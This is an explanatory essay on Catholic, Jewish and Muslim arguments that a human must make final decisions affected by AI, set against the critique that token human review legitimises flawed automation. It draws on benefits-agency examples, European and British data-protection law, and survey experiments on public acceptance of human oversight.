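# Religious demands for a human final decision, and the charge that they excuse automation

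## What religious bodies ask for and what the critics say

Several religious bodies hold that a human, not a machine, must make the final decision when artificial intelligence (AI) affects a person's life, freedom or livelihood. The Catholic Church has set out this demand most fully, in a papal speech, a Vatican note and an encyclical that appeared between June 2024 and May 2026. Critics, who mostly address government policies rather than church documents, doubt that such a rule protects anyone. They argue that an overworked official who defers to a computer program only signs its output and then answers for its mistakes. They add that the human signature makes the automation easier to accept.

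### One refusal of benefit

Suppose a disabled man applies to the public agency that pays for his home care to keep the hours he has had for years. A program compares his form with the agency's records and recommends refusing. A claims officer then sees two buttons on her screen, one to approve the recommendation, which ends his care, and one to reject it, which lets him keep it.

The case is invented, but its setting is common. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report from two American advocacy groups, describes benefits agencies that use algorithms for everything from data entry to deciding who is eligible and how much care each person gets. It traces serious harms to such systems, including ruined credit, lost independence and preventable deaths. Agencies may run millions of claims through these programs. They often buy them to save money and staff time, so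 the claims officer's attention is part of what her agency hoped to economise on.

The program in the claims officer's office might be used for decision support, where it gives advice and a person decides, or for delegation, where its output settles the case whether or not a person is formally involved. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban list several ways of dividing the work, and some are easy to classify. If an official uses the program's output as one tool in reaching her own decision, that is decision support. If she only enters information and the program makes the final determination, the agency has delegated the decision, no matter how much work she does. The claims officer keeps or changes a finished recommendation, which could be either, and the buttons on her screen don't show which.

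Engineers and lawmakers would say in both cases that the agency has a "human in the loop", meaning that the process cannot finish unless a person takes some action. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that having a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state bills that require human review. The term describes the person's place in the process without specifying what she does there.

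Suppose the officer handles 5,000 recommendations in a year and changes none of them. Her override rate, the share of the system's outputs that a human reviewer changes, is zero, and every applicant would have had the same result without her. If she also never examined the files, her approval was a rubber stamp, meaning a human approval that almost never changes the system's output and involves no judgment of the case. Decision support has then become delegation, even though nobody at the agency announced the change and the rules still describe her as the decision-maker.

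The officer's failure to judge the cases matters as much as the absence of overrides. A colleague might also approve every recommendation, but only after reading each file and telephoning the applicant's doctor when something looked odd. If the program made no mistakes that year, both officers would have the same override rate, although only the colleague would have caught a mistake had there been one. A higher rate doesn't prove much by itself either. An officer who rejected every tenth recommendation without looking would have an override rate of ten per cent but would not have judged any of the cases.

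A conscientious person may let a bad recommendation through because she had no time to read the file or because her supervisor frowns on disagreement. Another possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly define it as relying too much on algorithmic advice even in the face of "warning signals" from other sources. Suppose a program recommends refusing an applicant without taking account of a doctor's letter in his file, which states that he cannot dress or wash alone. An officer who reads the letter and still approves the refusal, because she assumes the program must have used information she lacks, shows automation bias. If the letter was never in the file she received, she makes the same error without any bias, and training her to be more sceptical would not have helped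 much.

If the applicant appeals and wins, the agency looks for whoever was responsible and finds the officer's name on the refusal. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone is designed to take the force of a crash and protect the driver, whereas here the human takes the blame and the technological system keeps its reputation. The term does not cover officials who are blamed for their own failings, such as an officer who had an hour for each file, full information and freedom to decide, but approved the refusal out of laziness.

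### The religious texts

In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, his address to G7 leaders on 14 June 2024, Pope Francis wrote that decision-making "must always be left to the human person". The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper, reported that he read only part of the speech aloud because of time limits; the full text went into the official record. In it, Francis also expressed a version of the critics' worry, writing that programs that help judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home sometimes risk "de facto delegating to a machine the last word" on that person's future.

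The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, followed on 28 January 2025. Two dicasteries (Vatican departments), one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, issued it with Francis's approval. The note places ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI on the human decision-makers. It says doctors should "never" delegate decisions about a patient's treatment to AI, but for social and economic decisions, the category nearest to the claims officer's, it asks people to be "cautious" about delegating judgments to algorithms.

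Leo XIV, Francis's successor, signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope. The Laudato Si' Action Platform's *Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) summarizes its subject as the safeguarding of human dignity in the age of AI. Catholic Outlook, in a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, describes *Antiqua et Nova* as groundwork by Vatican departments and the encyclical as carrying the full weight of the Church's social teaching. So when the texts differ in emphasis, a Catholic reader has reason to give the encyclical more weight than *Antiqua et Nova* or a speech to politicians.

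On the Protestant side, Andrew Walker, who teaches Christian ethics at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Kentucky, made a comparable demand about war in the March 2026 National Review article *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*. He accepts that AI may identify targets and sift intelligence, but insists that a human authorise any use of deadly force. He calls the move from "assistance" to "authorization" a tectonic moral shift. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between decision support and delegation. The article is one ethicist's argument and does not bind any Protestant church.

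### Three claims inside one charge

Critics often call human oversight a fig leaf, meaning that requiring it makes objectionable automation look acceptable without making it safer or fairer. The broad form of this charge, as applied to the religious demand, combines three claims that need different evidence.

One criticism is that the reviewer does not really decide. The claims officer has the legal power to reject the recommendation but, in practice, never uses it or never could. Researchers can test this claim about behaviour by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by examining what officials do with real cases.

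Another claim is that the reviewer takes the blame. This concerns whom the agency disciplines, whom a court holds liable and whom newspapers name after a mistake, so laboratory results on error-catching cannot settle it. The claim can also be true even if the officer bears some real responsibility. Catholic moral theology has long discussed people in her position in terms of cooperation in evil, its account of when it is wrong to contribute to another's wrongdoing. An officer who suspects that the program is unjust and keeps approving refusals may bear some moral responsibility, though her superiors bear more.

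The charge gets its name from the claim that legislators, managers and the public accept a program they would otherwise have resisted, because someone has promised them that a human being will make the final decision. The promise can have this effect before the officer has opened a single file, when the legislature votes or the agency signs the contract. This claim is the hardest to prove, because a critic has to show what people would have done without the promise, and they might have accepted the program anyway.

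Each claim can be true while the others are false. If the claims officer approves the outcome of every case unread, she does not decide. But she escapes the blame if the law makes the agency alone liable for wrongful refusals, and her presence reassures nobody if local newspapers have attacked the program for years.

An officer might instead make real decisions, reading the files and overturning many refusals. Then one applicant loses his care because a faulty data transfer removed his doctor's letter before the file reached her, and the agency fires her for it. She has become a moral crumple zone in that case, even though she really decided most of the others. Her example doesn't show whether the public has come to like the program.

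The claim about acceptance can also hold on its own. Suppose the officers are careful and the agency takes full responsibility, but the program applies a harsh formula that cuts everyone's hours. The officers correct every case in which the program misapplied the formula, but they have no power over the formula. A legislature that approved the scheme because "a person checks every case" has accepted an unjust rule on the basis of a check that catches errors in applying the rule but doesn't assess whether the rule is just.

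Separating the complaints also matters for choosing remedies. Moving liability from the officer to the agency would answer the complaint about blame, but the files would still go unread. Giving her more time for each file might make her decisions real, but it could also make the harsh formula look more respectable.

### Four positions

There are four broad responses. Some people require a human final decision because they believe no outcome touching life, freedom or livelihood should stand unless a person has settled it. Others reject this requirement as a cover, arguing that it does more to permit bad automation than to correct it. A third group wants a ban on delegation, so that decisions with the gravest stakes, such as killing, may not be left to a system at all. A fourth wants to make the human decision real through substantive oversight, which means review by someone with the time,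 information, skill and authority to reach a different decision. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Canberra Monologues*, which discusses the encyclical, takes this last position and calls on Australia to define "substantive human oversight rather than procedural human presence".

People can hold more than one of these positions at once. In one speech, Francis asked for proper human control over AI in general and for an eventual ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and strike targets without direct human intervention. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to consider first whether an algorithm suits the task, and to avoid using one if it doesn't. Even when an algorithm is suitable, they want human oversight with real power to intervene.

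The positions differ on whether a human decision is a sufficient safeguard, a necessary one or a misleading one. If it is sufficient, putting a person at the end of the process makes the use of AI acceptable. If it is necessary, leaving the person out makes the use wrong, but including her may not be enough to make it right. If it is misleading, her presence leads people to accept what they should refuse.

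In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican does not treat a human decision as sufficient. It also asks for trustworthy and transparent algorithms, and for regulation that keeps the organisations using them accountable. The criticism that a human decision is not enough therefore applies more strongly to a legislature that requires only a signature than to the Vatican's note. Arguably the most difficult part of the disagreement is that justice might require a human decision and a law demanding one might still do harm, if the people who pass it take the officer's signature as proof that somebody has judged the case.

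## The case for requiring a human final decision

Whether a human final decision is a necessary or a sufficient safeguard depends on the reasons for requiring it. Catholic teaching contains four reasons for it. If they succeed, each makes the decision necessary but not sufficient. However, two of them support only having a person somewhere in the process, and need an extra premise to show that a person must make the final decision.

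### Conscience

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* describes a moral agent as someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences (paragraph 39). It holds that only humans, not machines, fit this description, and that only a person can listen to conscience, discern with prudence and seek "the good that is possible in every situation". Leo XIV also reserves moral agency and conscience to persons in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

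Supporters of this requirement argue that deciding whether a disabled man keeps his home care is a moral act, because it means judging what the community owes him. They hold that only a moral agent can perform a moral act and that a program is not one, so a person must make the final decision.

The Vatican bases its claim about programs on a theory of intelligence. It follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. It treats both as the work of a whole person with a body, a history and relationships. It therefore objects to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if an observer cannot tell its behaviour from a person's, regardless of how that behaviour is produced. On this view, no improvement in a program's answers would make it a moral agent. Paragraph 32 is less categorical,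 stating that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open the possibility that a later machine could. Paragraph 39 contains no such qualification, and the argument needs this stronger claim to apply to future software.

A reader who thinks that having a mind depends on what a system can do, whatever it is made of, will reject the theory. She could still accept the narrower premise that nobody can dismiss, fine or shame a program. That premise might justify a law for now, but hardly a permanent principle.

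A different difficulty is that machines may become more accurate than people. Rabbi Daniel Nevins discusses this in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a responsum, or formal opinion on Jewish law, which the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved by 18 votes to none. He attributes 90 per cent of America's more than 30,000 annual road deaths to driver error, and notes that soldiers have the same failings as drivers and also feel fear. If autonomous systems came to act with more moral consistency than people, he writes, using them might be "arguably mandatory". He also gives an example that favours human judgment. In September 1983 Soviet sensors reported five incoming American missiles, and an operator who sensed something was wrong sought further radar confirmation before raising the alarm. Nevins asks whether an automated system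 would have waited. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary on his website, he accepts machine help with momentous decisions but insists that "a human must remain responsible", especially in matters of life and death.

The argument from conscience does not depend on people making fewer mistakes than machines, so better machine performance would not refute it. If a program wrongly refused care to one applicant in a hundred and unaided officers wrongly refused it to three, the argument would still favour leaving the decision to the officers, even though two more people in every hundred would lose their care. A defender can hope that an officer with a program would do better than either alone, but that is a prediction about behaviour, and an appeal to conscience cannot guarantee that it is correct.

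The argument also does not make a human decision sufficient. Moral agents can choose wrongly, and the Vatican acknowledges in paragraph 40 that "the shadow of evil" looms over AI as over every other field of human decision. An officer who approves a refusal without reading it has not consulted her conscience about the applicant, so the argument counts against her almost as much as against a program working alone.

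### Someone to answer for it

Leo argues in paragraph 105 that a decision needs someone who can answer for it. In an earlier note, the Vatican explained why AI makes such a person hard to find. Very deep neural networks reach results through processes that people struggle to follow, and the effects may appear only years later. The Vatican wants people to be accountable at each stage of a decision, not only at the end, because "full moral causality" belongs to persons.

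All this shows that somebody must answer for the decisions, but not yet that a person must make each one. The director of the benefits agency could take full responsibility for the results while letting a program settle every claim, much as a manufacturer answers for a product that no employee has inspected. The Vatican even seems to allow for this in paragraph 46, where it holds people who follow an AI system's results responsible "for the power they have delegated". That sentence, taken alone, doesn't forbid delegation.

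The gap closes if answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, not just accepting a penalty. The director can explain why the agency bought the program and what rules it applies, but unless someone has understood the disabled man's case, she cannot tell him why he, with his particular injuries, no longer needs help in the mornings. With that premise, the argument applies to the individual decision. It also sets a higher standard for the claims officer. If the officer can tell him only that the program recommended refusal, she has explained why she clicked but not why he should be refused help, whatever her legal liability.

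### Mercy

The Vatican fears that a program assessing people by their records may shut out "compassion, mercy, forgiveness" and the hope that people can change. In paragraph 94, the Vatican adds that past behaviour should not deprive a person of the opportunity to change and contribute to society. Leo also says in paragraph 102 that mercy and hope are not calculations.

A prisoner might ask to serve the rest of his sentence at home. A program that compares him with earlier prisoners shows that six in ten men with similar records reoffended. That figure may be accurate, but it describes a group, and the judge has to decide about one man, who may have become unlike that group over the past four years. If she releases him, she takes a risk in the hope that he won't reoffend. That hope is an attitude towards him, and she can hold it without disputing the figure.

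The mercy that the Vatican has in mind responds to one person. A legislature can write leniency into the program, for instance by making it ignore convictions more than ten years old. Such a rule may well be worth having, but it benefits everyone with an old conviction, whether or not they have changed. A harder objection to answer is that discretion allows prejudice as well as mercy. Two prisoners with identical records may fare differently because one has a kinder judge, or because a judge finds one of them easier to like. The Vatican warns that social prejudice can contaminate the data behind an algorithm, but judges can hold the same prejudice, and it may be harder to measure in them.

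The argument also covers fewer cases than the demand it supports. It fits sentencing, parole and perhaps lending or hiring, where a record can follow someone for decades. The disabled man wants the hours the rules entitle him to, and an accurate reading of his file would be enough to get them, without mercy. Even where mercy has a place, the person making the final decision must be allowed to show it, and an official who may reject a recommendation only for a data error is not.

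### Someone to appeal to

In paragraphs 103 and 104, Leo argues that a person judged by a system must be able to appeal to someone. In an appeal, the person gives reasons to someone who can understand them and change the result. The disabled man might explain that he managed the stairs on the day of his assessment only because his brother was holding him. A program with no field for that fact will return the same refusal no matter how often the agency runs it.

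But a language model could read his explanation and revise the result, so the argument cannot depend on machines being unable to take in new facts. A defender also has to claim that the agency owes the man a hearing from someone who can understand what losing his care would be like. This claim relies partly on the argument about conscience.

The argument also doesn't settle when a human must decide. An agency could let its program decide every claim and employ officers only to hear appeals. Whether that is tolerable depends on who manages to appeal and what happens in the meantime. A man who cannot dress alone may lose his care for months while he waits, and someone too ill to write a letter may never appeal. Where the harm comes quickly or cannot be undone, the argument supports a human decision before the refusal takes effect. For a minor penalty such as a library late fee, it supports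 only a phone number people can call to contest the decision afterward.

Leo's warning in paragraph 103 about a "veneer of neutrality" anticipates part of the critics' argument. A score looks like a measurement, and an applicant who would argue with an official may not know how to dispute a number. The official may also be reluctant to question it. The critics further charge that her signature makes the decision look even more respectable, which doesn't follow from Leo's warning but is compatible with it.

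### Rabbis, muftis and the qualified human

Some Jewish and Muslim authorities have addressed the narrower question of whether a machine may issue rulings on religious law. Their reasons apply to public offices only by analogy, because believers choose to consult a rabbi or a mufti but do not choose the officer who handles their claim. They are stricter than the Catholic texts in one respect, since they ask for a qualified human and describe the qualifications.

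In *AI for Halacha*, a reply to a reader, Rabbi Mann (2026) distinguishes between giving information about Jewish law and issuing a ruling. Where the law is settled, he expects that people will one day trust a machine as they now trust a knowledgeable friend. But he holds that new questions, and dilemmas with conflicting considerations, need a ruling from human scholars. He cites Deuteronomy 17, which sets out how to decide hard cases, and a passage of the Talmud in which the scholars' decision outweighs even a divine omen. If a divine omen cannot overrule the scholars, their authority presumably doesn't come from being most likely to be right, so a machine would not gain that authority by being more accurate.

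Mann also has practical doubts. He asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer, but they gave different answers for the foods on which authorities disagree. Better models could remove this doubt without affecting the argument from Deuteronomy.

*Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, an essay from the Israeli rabbinic organisation Tzohar, concedes much more. It allows that AI may come to write rulings nobody can distinguish from a great rabbi's. It adds that AI might even learn how emotion works in rulings, and that some rabbis rule with hardly any emotion anyway. Its case for a human rabbi rests instead on the rabbi's standing and the meeting between two people. In Exodus, Moses explains that those who come to him for judgment come "to seek God", so knowing that a person wrote the answer has value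 even if a machine would have produced the same words. No experiment on error-catching could refute this argument, but it is difficult to apply to a benefits office, where the applicant would probably accept a correct approval from anyone.

Among Muslims, the debate concerns fatwas, scholarly opinions on matters of faith and daily life. According to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance* (2025), the academy's secretary general, Koutoub Moustapha Sano, told a workshop in Singapore that AI is not qualified for *ijtihad*, independent reasoning from the sources of Islamic law to a ruling, because it cannot properly weigh conflicting evidence. He compared issuing fatwas without qualifications to practising medicine without a licence. He also recommended that specialised councils, rather than a single scholar,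 handle complex public questions, such as those in economics or medicine.

His point about weighing evidence concerns what machines can do, so better machines may weaken it. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Ayyad (2025), comes closer to the Catholic argument about mercy. In *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, he asks whether an algorithm can capture the "compassionate wisdom" that a fatwa requires. He leaves the question open, but wants AI to assist scholars, not replace them.

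### Judgment and signatures

All of these writers ask for more than a signature. In paragraph 74 the Vatican expects doctors to use "all their skill and intelligence" in reaching well-reasoned choices about their patients. Elsewhere in the note it says AI should assist human judgment without replacing it, and warns users against depending on it too heavily. A doctor who approves a computer's treatment plan without reading it fails the patient, even though the decision is formally hers. Mann, more bluntly, would let a scholar use AI only if the scholar knows "how to check everything before believing anything". He warns of a "horrible habit of believing too much", which is very close to automation bias. He adds that readers of printed anthologies of Jewish law already have this habit, so he doesn't regard it as unique to computers.

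Leo extends the demand beyond individual cases. In paragraph 109 he rejects confining communities to "mere oversight" after others have set the standards elsewhere. This objection applies to the agency with the harsh formula, where neither the officers nor the applicants have a say in the formula. On Leo's view, a careful reviewer at the end of the process cannot make up for excluding them when the formula was set.

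On 28 August 2026, Leo XIV addressed a public administration institute to which the Holy See belongs. In *Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives"*, Leo XIV (2026) said that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", and called this one of the serious problems of the day. Quoting paragraph 106 of the encyclical, he argued that prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes a slower pace in adopting AI are forms of responsible care for the human family. He observed that states struggle to regulate tools controlled by a few large companies, and encouraged his listeners to look for "ways and means" of humanising digital technology in public administration, but proposed none himself.

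### Who supplies the means

The popes and the Vatican departments say little about caseload, time or staffing, such as how many files a claims officer may receive in a day, how long she should have for each, and what happens to the queue if she takes longer. An agency that allows its officers two minutes per file can therefore require their signature and claim to have left the decision to a human.

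The Vatican comes nearest to the problem in paragraph 67, where it complains that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines, deskills them and confines them to rigid, repetitive tasks. It presents this as a wrong done to the worker, but applicants also suffer when an officer skims their files to keep up with a program. The passage is part of a discussion of labour, and the Vatican doesn't connect it with the responsibility for decisions that it assigns to people like that officer.

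Alexander Filipović (2025), a Catholic professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, saw a wider gap of this kind. In his commentary *Antiqua et nova: Anthropology and Social Ethics for our Technological Future*, he praised the note's account of the human person but found that it lacked a political perspective and neglected the step "from ethics to design". His example was the concentration of AI in a few companies, which the Vatican calls an ethical concern without explaining what anyone should do about it. His criticism applies at least as well to the example of the officer's two minutes.

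Defenders can reply that moral teaching sets ends and leaves the means to law and the professions. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity supports this division, since it holds that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones what the smaller ones can do well. The Vatican invokes it when it gives every level of society a share in managing AI. A parole board and a radiology ward need very different amounts of time per case, and a department for doctrine is badly placed to set either amount. Leo's address is consistent with this division, since he was speaking to people who know how public offices work.

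The reply is persuasive as a reason for not setting a number, but less persuasive as a reason for saying nothing, because a moral text can state a condition without fixing a figure. In *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 encyclical on labour, Leo XIII taught that a wage must be enough to support a frugal worker, but he named no sum. A religious text could likewise forbid employers to give an official more cases than she can examine. The Vatican already sets conditions for the machine, such as transparency, and Muslim jurists have set one for the human. Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025) includes a call to train muftis in AI as well as in Islamic law.

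An agency that allows two minutes per file still fails the standard these writers set, because its officers cannot exercise the judgment the requirement is meant to protect. But a refused applicant cannot enforce an encyclical. He can enforce only what his legislature took from it, and "a human must make the final decision" is much easier to copy into a statute than an account of what deciding involves.

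## The charge that the requirement makes automation acceptable

A rule that copies only the words "a human must make the final decision" may benefit the program more than the applicant. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks many governments have adopted such rules. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk-assessment tools.

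Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Twelve of these also let people request human review afterwards. Another fourteen documents stress the discretion of the person using the system. One of them, a Canadian directive, comes very close to the religious demand, since it requires a human to make the final decision whenever a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, because a reviewer can be a mere formality, but none defines the word precisely.

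Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies expect of them. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. They give officials and the public a false sense of security, which is strictly speaking the fig-leaf charge, and they shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

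### Green's evidence for the legitimizing effect

Green supports this argument with cases in which an institution defended a tool by pointing to the person using it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The judges worried about due process and the program's errors and biases, but they allowed trial courts to consult it in sentencing if the sentencing judge exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. They upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the scores.

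Green considers this reasoning circular. The scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a court has no reason to look at them if they are not allowed to change any. He concludes that a court unwilling to allow COMPAS without a human had little evidence for allowing it with one.

His other cases come from public agencies. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the human services department uses a program that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home because of neglect or abuse. When people feared that the program would decide cases, the department replied that supervisors had "full discretion". Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers receive, but described it as only a "second opinion" when the public raised concerns.

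These cases show what officials said to defend a tool, but not how many people they persuaded. Green did not survey the public or compare places that require a human reviewer with places that don't. *Loomis* is his best example because the court itself made its permission conditional on the judge's discretion. Even so, judges who wanted to allow risk scores might have found another reason.

Green presents the legitimizing effect as a result of reviewers' failures, but he also argues that it would persist if they succeeded. Some critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which would get worse if the software became more accurate. An officer who corrected every false match would not answer that objection but would make it harder to press. Likewise, careful officers at the benefits agency would make its harsh formula harder to challenge without answering the objection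 to it.

### From decision-maker to adviser

Suppose the benefits agency proposes to let its program end people's home care with no human involved. Disability groups protest, and legislators refuse to fund a machine that ends disabled people's care. The agency then adds the claims officer, with her two buttons, and resubmits the plan. It now calls the program decision support, although the code is the same.

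The protesters find their arguments harder to use. When they say that a program cannot understand what losing care means, the agency answers that the program doesn't decide. If they show that one recommendation in ten is wrong, the agency says the officer is there to catch such mistakes. To rebut this, they would need to know how many files she handles in a day and how often she rejects a recommendation, but the agency holds those records. Any law that covers only automated decisions may also no longer apply to the program.

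A British inquiry into hiring found the relabelling in practice. In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on employers that use software to screen applicants. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most had thought their tools only supported decisions. They therefore lacked sufficient safeguards, such as monitoring for bias and protecting applicants' rights.

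The employers may have been sincere, which makes the problem harder to prevent than deliberate evasion, because a manager who believes that her recruiters make the decisions has no reason to check. The inquiry documents how the label took the place of the safeguards, though it doesn't establish that the label stopped anyone from objecting.

### The word "solely" in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless, for instance, they have explicitly consented. Ending someone's home care would surely count as a significant effect. But on a literal reading, the claims officer's click means the decision was not solely automated, so the applicant loses the protection. As Green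 points out, the article may therefore encourage organisations to add a superficial reviewer.

Regulators tried to close this loophole through guidance. In 2018 a working party of European data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The ICO likewise warned in 2020 that a rubber-stamped decision still falls under Article 22. Green reports that some guidance also treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. That test is easy to apply but crude, because a careful officer with a good program would fail it, and an agency could pass it by telling its staff to reject a few recommendations a week.

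In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule even harder to avoid, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender usually cannot explain a score that another company produced.

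After this judgment, the score can still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs at the end of the process. By analogy, the program's recommendation in the benefits office could count as the decision if the claims officer relies on it heavily enough. The applicant still has to establish how heavily the officer relied on it, and the court didn't specify what percentage would be enough.

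The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal, made on 19 November 2025, is part of a wider package that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks. EDRi (2026), a digital rights network, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would next negotiate with the other EU institutions. In late October 2026, Article 22 still applied in its original form, but the negotiators could still change it.

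Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The ICO calls it "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

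The same Act wrote the regulators' test into statute. The provision for law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as the Act amended it, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22A uses the same test for everyone else. A British agency therefore gains less from a token reviewer than it used to, because the reviewer's signature no longer takes the decision outside the rules, and the agency can automate many decisions openly if it tells people and lets them contest the result. It may still be tempted to use a token reviewer, because calling the program advice would spare it those duties. Employers have evidently misjudged what counts as meaningful involvement without meaning to. An impact assessment from the ICO (2026) in May noted that organisations were applying the idea inconsistently.

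### Does a reviewer win people over?

The law shows that organisations have had a reason to add a token reviewer. The experimental evidence on whether one reassures the public is thin. In most of the studies, people rate imaginary systems, and none of those described here follows a real agency before and after it adds a reviewer. The findings suggest that a human reviewer raises approval somewhat, but they conflict on whether her presence makes people overlook a program's faults.

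Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* contains the result most favourable to Green. In their study, 294 Americans each read thirty short descriptions of decisions made by a computer program, on matters ranging from potholes to parole, and rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers varied the program's stated error rate from 10 to 50 per cent, independently of the oversight.

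Programs overseen by a professional scored 8.94 on average. The score fell to −3.86 when the organisation only notified people that it used a program, and to −26.39 with neither safeguard. Every ten percentage points of error lowered a program's score by 10.8 points. By these estimates, adding a human overseer where there had been no safeguard offset roughly thirty percentage points of error. Oversight scored about 19 points higher than notice for parole but only 2 points higher for potholes, so oversight reassured people most where a mistake would do the most harm.

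However, the descriptions didn't mention what the professional did. Respondents read the error rate first and then learned that the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision", so some may have assumed that this person would correct the errors. If so, they were rewarding a promise of correction, as the fig-leaf charge predicts, but they still cared about accuracy.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, came closer to testing a rubber stamp, because they told participants how much the human did. Each of their 1,598 American participants read about one of four procedures, applied to police patrols, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 and guessed its accuracy on a similar scale.

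| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person, without a program | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who always makes their own analysis as well as using the program's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person who usually relies on the program alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The program, with no human override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated the person who usually relied on the program about as fair as a person who did all the work, and the difference of 0.05 was not statistically significant. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the public will recognize how little a passive reviewer does. But the passive reviewer scored only 0.20 points higher than the program alone, and the active reviewer scored a further 0.36 points higher, so participants did care what the person did once they knew. Voters who hear only that "a person makes the final decision" don't have that information. The researchers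 also did not hold accuracy constant across the procedures, although the fully automated one still ranked last after they adjusted for participants' guesses about accuracy.

A British experiment found much less evidence that human involvement makes people accept automation. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people to choose between pairs of systems for issuing work visas or parking permits. The systems varied randomly in cost, accuracy, transparency and the share of the decision left to the algorithm. More human involvement made a system more popular for visas, and for parking permits when officials had little discretion. When officials had a lot of discretion over permits, participants preferred to limit the human share to 25 per cent. All these effects were small compared with those of cost and accuracy.

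Horvath and his co-authors also tested whether human involvement made people more forgiving of a system that was inaccurate, secretive or expensive, and found little evidence that it did, apart from some extra tolerance for costly parking permits. Their results may differ from Waldman and Martin's partly because of the task. Someone comparing two systems side by side can see that one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 99 per cent, whereas a legislature usually votes on one scheme, and its supporters choose which facts to stress.

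Officials' reactions may matter more than the public's, since officials choose the systems. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compared how 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens viewed automated decisions in child protection. Leaving discretion to a human increased perceived legitimacy in both groups, especially among the administrators. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its advice, though their adjustments made the final estimates worse. Their position was closer to that of an official using a program than to that of an applicant awaiting a decision.

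A bare promise of human supervision may also reassure fewer people than it once did. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey and found that far fewer people in the later one wanted AI to decide while a human merely stood ready to intervene. Hiring was the exception, with support rising slightly from 17.67 to 20.12 per cent. *Balancing automation and discretion* studied 43 people using a self-service kiosk. Their ratings of automated and supervised decisions did not differ significantly, but in interviews they asked for meaningful rather than symbolic oversight.

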